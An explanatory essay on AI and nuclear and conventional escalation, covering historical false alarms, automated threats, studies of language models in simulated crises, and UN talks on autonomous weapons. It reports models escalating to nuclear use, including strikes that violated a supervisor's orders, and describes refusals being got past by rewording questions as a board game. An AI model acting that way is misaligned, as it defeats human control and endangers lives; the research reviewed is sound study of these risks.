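A country that responds slowly to an attack may lose a ship or a radar station, so each side has a reason to program its systems to react quickly to signs of one. But one side's system may treat the other's defensive response as an attack. The two sides keep their software secret and can't test it together, so nobody knows how the systems will interact. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions the resulting fear of "flash wars", the military counterpart of the 2010 stock market flash crash. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking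 Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) of RAND conclude that machines could cause inadvertent escalation because they decide quickly and in ways that people don't expect.

Such an exchange could spread to nuclear forces because they share equipment with conventional forces. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. SIPRI warns that if an automated cyberattack disabled such a satellite during a conventional war, its owner might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

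The numbers in this example are invented. A false alarm causes one system to make a move. After each move, the other side's system responds with a further step 90% of the time. Human review cuts that rate to 45%.

| Who reviews the responses | Chance of at least ten further steps |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35% |
| One side | 0.9<sup>5</sup> × 0.45<sup>5</sup>, or about 1.1% |
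| Both sides | 0.45<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.03% |

If the steps are independent, as in the illustration, modest restraint at each one makes a long chain very unlikely, and restraint by even one side helps a lot. Suppose instead that reviewers trust their systems throughout half of all crises and stop the chain immediately in the other half. The chance of a first response is still 45%, but ten further steps now follow 17% of the time.

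The illustration also leaves out how often false alarms occur, how serious each step is and how much a delay could harm the side that reviews. Fear may make each response more likely than the last, or leaders may telephone each other and stop escalating. A call might achieve less if an AI system caused the incident, because a government may be unable to explain why its system acted or to promise that it won't act that way again. Fujimoto and Benz cite AI policy researcher Chris Meserole's argument that such an accident would be very hard to de-escalate if the other side took it for aggression.

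### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile. Four more reports followed. Soviet leaders were already worried that a NATO exercise planned for later that autumn was a cover for an invasion. The officer in command of the bunker, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false, and no missiles arrived.

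*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the probable cause. The satellites viewed the American missile fields from a very low angle, which was meant to reduce stray light. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, a satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up. High clouds then seem to have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors, which registered it as rocket flames.

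Petrov used knowledge that was not in the satellite data. He expected a real attack to involve a huge number of missiles, not five. The satellite system was also new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) reports that he later described "a funny feeling in my gut".

A hypothetical calculation illustrates his reasoning about the five missiles. Suppose the chance of an American attack that night was 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a false alarm like this one was 1 in 100. If a real attack would always begin with five missiles, the probability that the alarm was real would be about 9%. If only 1 real attack in 100 would begin that way, the probability would be about 0.1%.

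A rule-following system could have made the same calculation only if someone had programmed it with how the United States was likely to attack and how often its own sensors failed. To identify the cause, it would also have needed the information that clouds could look like missiles, which its designers apparently had not foreseen. A simpler rule to ignore fewer than six missiles would have dismissed the false alarm that night, but it would also have ignored a small strike on Moscow. Waiting for radar confirmation would have been safer, but the radars gave only about 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites were meant to give 30. The Soviet Union later added a satellite with a view of the missile fields from another angle.

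Petrov may not have prevented a war by himself. Several levels of command stood between him and a launch, and Soviet plans may have required waiting for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. But his reasoning would have failed if the clouds had looked like a larger attack. Forden suggests in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the Soviet Union might then have launched its missiles by mistake.

People don't always use their judgement so well. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would contain them, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. Pavel Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes one such warning on 3 June 1980, when a faulty 47-cent chip made American displays show 2 incoming missiles, then 200, and later 2,020.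 The sensors had detected nothing, and the warning centre reported this within about three minutes. Bomber crews still started their engines, a flying command post took off, and the alert took 33 minutes to end.

Three days later the same fault sent the crews back to their aircraft, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors. Podvig concludes that a human in the loop guarantees little, because checklists and the expectation of an attack can easily override judgement.

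### How automation could prevent a war

Past false alarms also give a reason to build better machines. Forden examined four. In 1979 someone had loaded a training tape of a Soviet attack into an American warning computer, and in 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. The other two were the alarms of 1980 and 1983. In all but the 1983 case, early-warning satellites helped show that no massive attack was under way. AI that recognised launches sooner or more reliably would give leaders more time to think. But its developers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks, because there has never been a real nuclear missile attack.

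Machines that can hold their fire, like the robot that waits to see who gets out of a car, could also prevent mistakes in a crisis between states. States may find the loss of an uncrewed vehicle easier to forgive, too. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But states may send drones to places where they would not risk a pilot, which could make such incidents more common.

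Armed forces have reason to be cautious about automation because they want weapons that work, and leaders want to decide for themselves whether to start a nuclear war. Horowitz therefore expects states with secure retaliatory forces to avoid dangerous kinds of automation. States that feel vulnerable, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan, may be more tempted to use them. He thinks the risk is greatest while a technology is new and people overrate it. After some failures, they may trust it too little and ignore accurate information.

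The risk depends largely on what the software does. Detecting a launch sooner gives people more time to decide how to respond, but that time is lost if the software responds without them. Better detection also has a drawback, because it may help a state find its rival's submarines.

### Are automated nuclear threats more believable?

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because retaliation could destroy the country that carried it out. As in the earlier bargaining example, a side may gain by making itself unable to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling compared this to a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel, so that the oncoming driver has to swerve. A leader might make a similar commitment by giving a computer control over a nuclear launch.

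The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, to guarantee retaliation. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and could not reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a fully automated system could instead help an aggressor.

In the survey's scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. All respondents first read a vague version of this warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon. In one version of this threat, Vladimir Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Two samples of the British public each read one version, while members of parliament (MPs) read both in random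 order. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

| | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 11% | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
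| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28% against 26%) |

The 2023 survey included a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed it from the later surveys, which made them a harder test. Making the threat explicit had a clearer effect than automating it. In the first survey, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied a vague warning, compared with 56% if NATO defied an explicit threat.

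Oddly, automation made MPs more willing to back down without making the threat more believable to them. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates, or that they thought an automated threat would be easier to cite as an excuse. The surveys did not test either explanation. The paper calls the effects "meaningful but modest". The surveys measured people's reactions to a hypothetical threat, not how AI would behave in a crisis. Other researchers study that by having language models act out simulated crises.

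The scenario also stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was on, which removed a major obstacle. A real government would struggle to prove that its system was on without revealing the code, and rivals might suspect a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz think that even a doubtful claim might frighten a rival enough that it would consider backing down.

If the claim were true, the state that made it would also be in danger. The threat is believable because nobody has to approve the launch, but this also means that nobody could stop a launch after a false alarm. If the risk of an accidental launch were 1% a month, the risk over a year would be about 11%.

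## How do language models behave when they face each other in a simulated crisis?

Language models can take the place of human players in war games, where players act as governments or armies in an imagined conflict. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) let five models lead rival nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that those models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study of 12 newer models with similar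 results, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

### A nuclear tournament

In a more elaborate test, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

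On each turn, both players assess the situation and predict the opponent's next move. Each then announces an intention and chooses an action, which need not match the announcement. Neither sees the other's choice until both have moved. The 30 possible actions form a ladder, with eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one action that returns all forces to where they stood before the crisis. The other 21 rise from diplomatic protests through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The player who chooses the higher rung gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead wins the game.

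Claude crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. At least one side crossed it in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. These figures may slightly overstate actual use, because a threat to destroy cities ranks above a battlefield strike on the escalation ladder and so counts as crossing the threshold.

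No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action they took was a return to the positions before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of all actions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

Deadlines reversed the rankings. The table counts wins against other models.

| | No deadline | Deadline of 12 to 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
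| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly announced restraint and practised it, and its opponents took advantage. It crossed the threshold for tactical use in 17% of those games, but in every game with a deadline. Opponents that had come to treat it as harmless were unprepared for the change.

A player who is behind on the last turn has little to lose. Suppose a nuclear strike would give it a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of mutual destruction, while holding back means certain defeat. If a win is worth 1, and destruction and defeat are both worth 0, the strike has an expected value of 0.3, compared with 0 for holding back. A leader who rated destruction at −5 would value the strike at (0.3 × 1) + (0.2 × −5) = −0.7 and would accept defeat.

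The deadlines may not explain the whole reversal, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening stories. In one, the players read that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the end of their government. Payne concedes that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories.

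The game also has accidents. When a player takes an action at the level of a nuclear warning or above, the game may replace it with one that is one to three rungs higher. The chance is 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high the player has rated the risk of miscalculation. Only that player learns that the escalation was unintended. If both players take such actions for ten turns with a 10% risk each time, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. In the tournament, 86% of games had an accident.

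This rule produced two of the three full nuclear wars. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, and the accident raised its move one rung, to full nuclear war. In the other, it chose several strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident raised its move three rungs. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, in the scenario that favoured striking first. The tournament is therefore much stronger evidence that models will go close to the top of the ladder, where a small error can be catastrophic, than that they will choose total war.

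### Attack or do nothing

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) reduced the crisis to a repeated game in which every player either attacks or does nothing each round, and the first attack ends the game. Chupilkin calls this a security dilemma, but the payoffs are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting.

In the basic version, two players compete without knowing how long the game will last. Each of the other versions makes one change, either adding a third player, revealing that there are exactly ten rounds, or letting the players send public messages. Each model played 20 games of each version against copies of itself, for a total of 80 games per version. The table shows how many ended in war.

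| | Basic version | Three players | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

A third player adds another possible attacker. If each copy of GPT-5 Mini attacked independently with a probability of 50%, war would break out in 75% of two-player games and 87.5% of three-player games. Restraint also becomes riskier, because if two rivals are each independently 80% likely to hold back, the chance that both do is only 64%. The fear of being struck first, which weakens crisis stability, therefore grows with the number of rivals. This fear is the likelier explanation for Claude Sonnet's wars, since Sonnet never attacked a lone opponent but fought in 6 of 20 three-player games.

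Repeated play normally gives players a reason for restraint, but knowing which round is the last removes it. In round ten, restraint can't bring any later benefit, so both players should attack. Both can foresee this in round nine, so holding back then gains them nothing either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Several models wrote out the argument step by step, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first round. The basic version also stopped after ten rounds, so the two versions differed only in whether the players knew when the game would end.

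The prospect of being able to talk seems to have persuaded more players to wait one round, and with or without messages, a game with no war in the first round almost always stayed peaceful. Players could promise restraint, and GPT-5 even proposed a rule that nobody should attack without announcing it a round ahead. But players could read each other's messages only from the second round on, so these promises can't have prevented attacks in the first round, when 33 of the 34 wars in the version with messages began.

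The models' written explanations fit these accounts. GPT-5 justified attacking as a way to avoid the worst payoff, while Claude Sonnet wrote of testing whether the other side would cooperate. The explanations are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because the required answer format put the action before the reasoning, so some may justify a choice the model had already made. The game is also too simple for a player to make a small concession, ask for a delay or respond proportionately to a minor provocation.

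### One question at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models without an opponent. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and the researchers asked eight models what a given state should do. They put different real states in the same situation, added sentences that raised the pressure, and posed each version five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

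Half of the scenarios concern escalation. The options are to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, and to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

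The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the runs included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. A single run can therefore miss a dangerous answer. If a model recommends a nuclear option 20% of the time in some situation, one run has an 80% chance of missing it, and five runs have a 33% chance. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

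How often the models chose a nuclear option depended more on which state they advised than on added pressure. On average, they chose one in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised a model's rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences between states a bias, because some of them may reflect real policy. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

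### Why the results differ so much

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models, each advising an invented state whose leaders expected to win and whose opponent could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 was also tested in the tournament and the benchmark, so its results show how much its behavior depends on the test.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
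| Jensen and colleagues | One question about a real state, with five options | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A live opponent for up to 40 turns | Crossed the threshold for tactical use in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | A live opponent for up to 20 turns | Crossed it in every game |
| Touchent, in English | One decision, instructions to win and no possible retaliation | Launched in every run, even when it was already winning |

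Part of the gap arises because a longer game gives players more chances to use a nuclear weapon. If a player had a 2% chance of using one on each turn, the chance of at least one use in 15 turns would be 26%, or 45% with two such players. That is still far below the 95% of tournament games in which one was used, so the models must also have behaved differently there.

One reason is that the models face a live opponent. In a scenario about keeping allies, GPT-5.2 played a restrained game against itself, but a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities. Each player responds to the other's moves, and no set of separate questions can reproduce the escalation that can result.

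The game's incentives may matter even more. In Payne's game, the side that escalates further gains territory, so a concession brings the opponent closer to victory. Nuclear strikes weaken both sides' armed forces, but the scoring doesn't penalize civilian deaths. The briefing also described one leader as unpredictable and fond of risk. A model trying to play its part well would escalate under these conditions, so the complete absence of concessions may result as much from the rules as from the models.

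In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) report direct evidence for this, which they found by chance. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they note that their game also differed from Payne's because it had no menu of actions.

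In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the training data instead, which they think contains far more reasoning about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation. This can't be the whole explanation if changing the objective is enough to turn peace into nuclear war, because the training data stays the same. But Touchent's results suggest that it plays some part. Claude Sonnet 4.6, when already winning, launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. In a further test with English prompts, it launched in 93% of runs if told to reason in English and in 37% if told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned moral consequences that were not in the prompt, perhaps because Japanese texts describe nuclear weapons more from the victims' side. Five of the other models launched in nearly all conditions,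 whatever the language.

A fixed menu of options can also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, the models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation. They chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time proposed to cooperate under certain conditions. Several models had looked hostile to arms control in the main test, where the only choices were to cooperate or not. Letting models describe their moves in their own words avoids this problem, but a referee must then decide what each move achieves. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, had AI judges rule twice on the same moves with the same dice rolls. The judges changed 14% to 16% of the outcomes when they could rule freely, but 3% to 6% when they started from a rulebook.

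A simulation's rules can also determine how a crisis ends. Every game in Payne's tournament had a winner, because the territorial balance decided any game that ran out of time. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes simulations that most often ended in stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining, and in which nuclear strikes were usually limited.

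Invented states keep a model from relying on what it knows about real countries, but they may also hide how it would treat those countries. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) tested newer models in November. In one scenario, a country at war can save 1,000 of its civilians only by destroying a missile battery, and the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked in 21 of 32 runs when the enemy was fictional, in 27 when it was Chinese and in none when it was American. With the same wording, it attacked in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, but never when it played China against the United States.

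This was an informal test with few runs, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the same pattern. The result does suggest that newer models can still be very sensitive to the names in a scenario. A test with invented states would have given Sonnet 5.5 a middling score and missed the difference.

Few of these studies include people, so it is hard to know whether the models are unusually warlike. People use nuclear weapons in war games too, as some groups did in the games about hacked command systems. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models and groups of university students the same exercises about real states. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Every model chose more severe actions in the second round, while the students' choices became moderately more severe.

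The models in that study mostly explained their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, even though some favoured sanctions where the students preferred to coordinate with allies. A reader who judged a recommendation by its tone could easily miss how forceful it was.

### What follows for military use

Language models are more likely to affect a nuclear crisis as advisers, by summarising intelligence or drawing up options, than by deciding whether to launch weapons. Nobody in this research proposes giving them that decision. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) rejects the idea outright, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of such decisions. Slovic and Lin's *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) warns that current systems could speed up escalation, worsen leaders' blind spots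 and overwhelm them with information.

Unstable advice is a problem even when a human makes the final decision. An officer who asks a model once may receive a recommendation for a nuclear threat and mistake it for a considered judgement, even though the same question would have produced a different answer a minute later. Staff could reduce this danger by asking several times and showing commanders how much the answers vary. They would have to do this before a crisis, because a commander with five minutes to decide has little use for conflicting answers.

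Armed forces would also need to test a system with the instructions, time limits and country names it will be given in service. GPT-5.2 looked almost passive in open-ended games, so it would have passed a safety test without deadlines. Objectives need particular care because an army will tell its planning software what it wants to achieve, and stating an objective was the change that led to nuclear strikes in League and Dawson's third game. If larger experiments confirm the result, an instruction such as "win the dispute" could be more dangerous than any tendency of the model itself.

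The high rates of nuclear use in some games depend on rules that leave out most of what a leader fears, and on general-purpose models that may treat the crisis as a game. They are therefore not estimates of how often a real system would recommend a launch. The benchmark's low rate of 1.9% doesn't prove that models are safe either, because a model with that rate would recommend nuclear use about 19 times in 1,000 such crises.

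Tests can also make models look less restrained than they would be in practice. Touchent presented the launch as a move in a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons. Such a refusal might stop a careless user in a command post, but in the experiment a little rewording was enough to get past it.

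## Can autonomous weapons be limited by agreement?

Governments widely accept that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether these weapons also need their own rules, and whether those rules should be binding. They have argued about this since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states, including the United States, Russia and China.

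### The convention and its consensus rule

The CCW dates from 1980. Most of its rules are in five protocols, the latest from 2003. Each protocol covers one kind of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers, and binds only the states that join it.

Members decide by consensus, so a single objection defeats a proposal. If each of the 128 members were independently 99% likely to accept a proposal, the chance of no objection would be only 28%. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports criticism that the rule in effect lets any state veto progress. But the rule also keeps the states with the most advanced weapons in the talks, and they are more likely to follow rules they have accepted.

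According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the convention's members held three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. The group produced 11 guiding principles but no treaty. Speaking on behalf of 16 states, Switzerland (2021) told the convention's review conference that the group's latest results had "disappointed us deeply". In 2023 members asked the group for the elements of an "instrument", a word that covers both a treaty and voluntary guidelines. The group agreed on these elements on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

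### Banning some systems and regulating the rest

Most states that want new rules favour banning some autonomous weapons and limiting the others. The Red Cross's *Future generations must be protected* (2024) proposes a version of this that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Limits on the rest could cover what types of target a weapon may search for, where, and for how long.

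Under such rules, a ship could still use an automatic gun against incoming missiles. A drone that hunts for radars might be legal for two hours over a desert but not for two weeks over a city. A drone that searches a town for enemy soldiers would be illegal even if it never mistook a civilian for one. Banning such drones would go well beyond the current law of war, which generally allows attacks on enemy soldiers.

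The elements the experts agreed on in September are weaker. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report, says they call for a responsible human chain of command, for limits on targets, duration and area, and for a way to stop the weapon where feasible. They also call for safeguards against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too much. But the experts could not agree on specific bans.

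Le Poidevin, a Reuters reporter, wrote on the last day of the talks that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. At a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil complained that the final text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability, which had been in every earlier draft. France and Spain said at the same meeting that the text still combined prohibitions with regulations. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the text restates general prohibitions in the law of war without adding a ban on any particular kind of autonomous weapon.

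### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and had to decide what the experts should do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee on the subject, proposed two years. The United States wanted a non-binding document and suggested a five-year mandate, with a report to the next review conference in 2031.

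| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Committee chair | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 163 to 5 with 9 abstentions to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

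A state could vote for that resolution without wanting a treaty, because the text did not say the instrument should be binding. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, gives a narrower count made halfway through the conference. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, so some may be less committed than the title suggests. But even a firm majority of 98 could not have overcome opposition from the United States and Russia under the consensus rule.

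The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. Members had failed to agree on an agenda and rules of procedure, but they gave the experts a new two-year mandate. The group must write, by consensus, an instrument "without prejudging its nature" that sets out how the law of war applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. It will also consider whether the law needs further development. Its 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the text, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The decision does not contain the word "negotiate". The first session runs from 1 to 5 March 2027.

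Accounts of the result differ in tone. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss government statement calling the outcome a "significant step forward" and a news report calling it a minimal consensus. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

The mandate improves on the previous one because the experts must now write a complete text, rather than only list what it might contain. But the opponents of a treaty gave up very little, since any of them can still block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028, as they blocked treaty negotiations in 2026.

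### Is the existing law enough?

The law of war already forbids attacking civilians and using weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target. An army would therefore already be breaking the law if it released a drone in a city knowing that the drone could not tell military lorries from civilian ones. The United States argues that nobody has shown a need for further legal limits, and that autonomy can make attacks safer for civilians. It prefers a voluntary document because states could apply it at once, without ratification, and revise it as the technology changes.

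Russia also sees no convincing case for new restrictions, and says each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. India worries that a treaty might stigmatise new technology and hinder civilian research. Breaking Defense (2023) reported an older American objection that a treaty would hold back only the states that obeyed it. Singapore also hopes for binding rules but doubts they would work if the states with the most capable weapons refused to join.

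Supporters of a treaty reply that general rules leave too much to each government's interpretation. The law requires commanders to take feasible precautions, but doesn't say how long a drone may search for targets after its launch. Austria fears that countries will interpret the rules differently, and New Zealand says a treaty would create common standards. The talks lend this view some support, since the United States said in September that the experts still needed time to work out how existing rules apply to the use of these weapons, and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. If so, existing law is less clear than the American position suggests, although guidelines might be enough to clarify it.

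Guidelines could not settle the dispute over weapons that target people. If a machine could reliably tell soldiers from civilians, current law would probably allow it to attack the soldiers. The Red Cross would still want it banned, partly because it thinks a machine should not decide whether a person lives or dies.

### Why compliance is hard to check

An inspector can count missiles or measure enriched uranium, but autonomy lies mainly in software. A drone that selects its own targets can use the same camera, computer and radio as a piloted drone with automatic terminal guidance. After an inspection, the owner could make the piloted drone autonomous by swapping the program or changing a setting.

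States would also be reluctant to show the code because it would reveal which targets the drone recognises and how to fool it. Wreckage from the battlefield may not settle the matter either, as with Russia's V2U.

Armies would be strongly tempted to cheat. In the earlier example of heavy jamming, an army that kept its promise to use pilots would get 70% fewer hits than with autonomous drones, and would not know whether the enemy had kept the same promise. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which neither player can see what the other did, even after the round is over.

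Many states must already review new weapons under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, as Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) points out. But each state conducts its own reviews and usually keeps them secret. A software update long after the review might also change how a drone selects targets.

Some rules would be easier to check than others. An inspector could see whether a drone has a receiver through which an operator could call off an attack, though not whether anyone would use it. A treaty could also require armies to record who authorised each attack and to show the records to investigators after a suspected violation. An army could forge the records, but it would have to make them consistent with radio intercepts, satellite pictures and the accounts of its own soldiers. Comparing the records with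 this evidence might expose a large programme of illegal attacks, but probably not an isolated attack.

### Lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

The CCW's ban on blinding lasers shows that a weapons ban can hold without inspections. Members adopted it in 1995, before any army had widely used such weapons, and 111 states had joined by May 2026. It forbids lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not the lasers soldiers use to measure distances, some of which can damage eyes.

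The United States had been developing weapons that the ban might cover, and changed its policy only weeks before the vote. It gave up little of military value, because soldiers had many other ways to disable an enemy. Autonomous weapons are more useful, particularly where jamming is heavy, so the comparison probably makes a ban on them look easier than it would be.

Landmines were harder to ban. In 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, and in 1997 they completed a ban on anti-personnel mines. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and states adopted a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither treaty. The landmine treaty still had some influence on states that stayed out. The United States,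 for example, almost never used anti-personnel mines for decades, although in 2024 it agreed to supply some to Ukraine.

Both treaties have recently lost members. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five border Russia, which had joined neither treaty and was using both weapons in Ukraine. Ukraine said in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the landmine treaty, which does not let a state withdraw during a war.

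These departures support Singapore's doubts. A state may give up a weapon in peacetime and want it back when a neighbour that kept it becomes threatening. Most members have stayed, however, and the treaties have made the weapons harder to buy and more embarrassing to use. Campaigners could hope for a similar effect from a treaty on autonomous weapons, even if the main military powers refused to join. The effect would be weaker in one respect, because observers can tell from a minefield that someone laid mines but cannot tell from a drone strike who or what chose the target.

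The vote of 163 to 5 suggests that enough states might be willing to negotiate such a treaty through the General Assembly or at a separate conference, but not all of them want to leave the CCW. South Africa, which supports a negotiating mandate, warned in September that moving the talks would deepen divisions. Belgium, one of the seven states that proposed a protocol, warned before the conference that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would significantly weaken confidence in the convention. The new mandate gives these states a reason to wait until 2028.

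### Promises about nuclear weapons

Nuclear-armed states have found it easier to promise that humans will control nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan as having made this promise in some form, with Israel and North Korea as the exceptions.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower because it covers only the decision itself, not software that helps inform it, such as a system that reports an incoming attack. Russia, India and Pakistan have accepted the principle of human control but did not join the 2022 commitment.

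These promises are easy to make, since few leaders want a computer to start a nuclear war. They would still rule out a fully automatic launch system like the one in the survey of British MPs. But they include no inspections, and other states could not easily tell whether a government had secretly built such a system.

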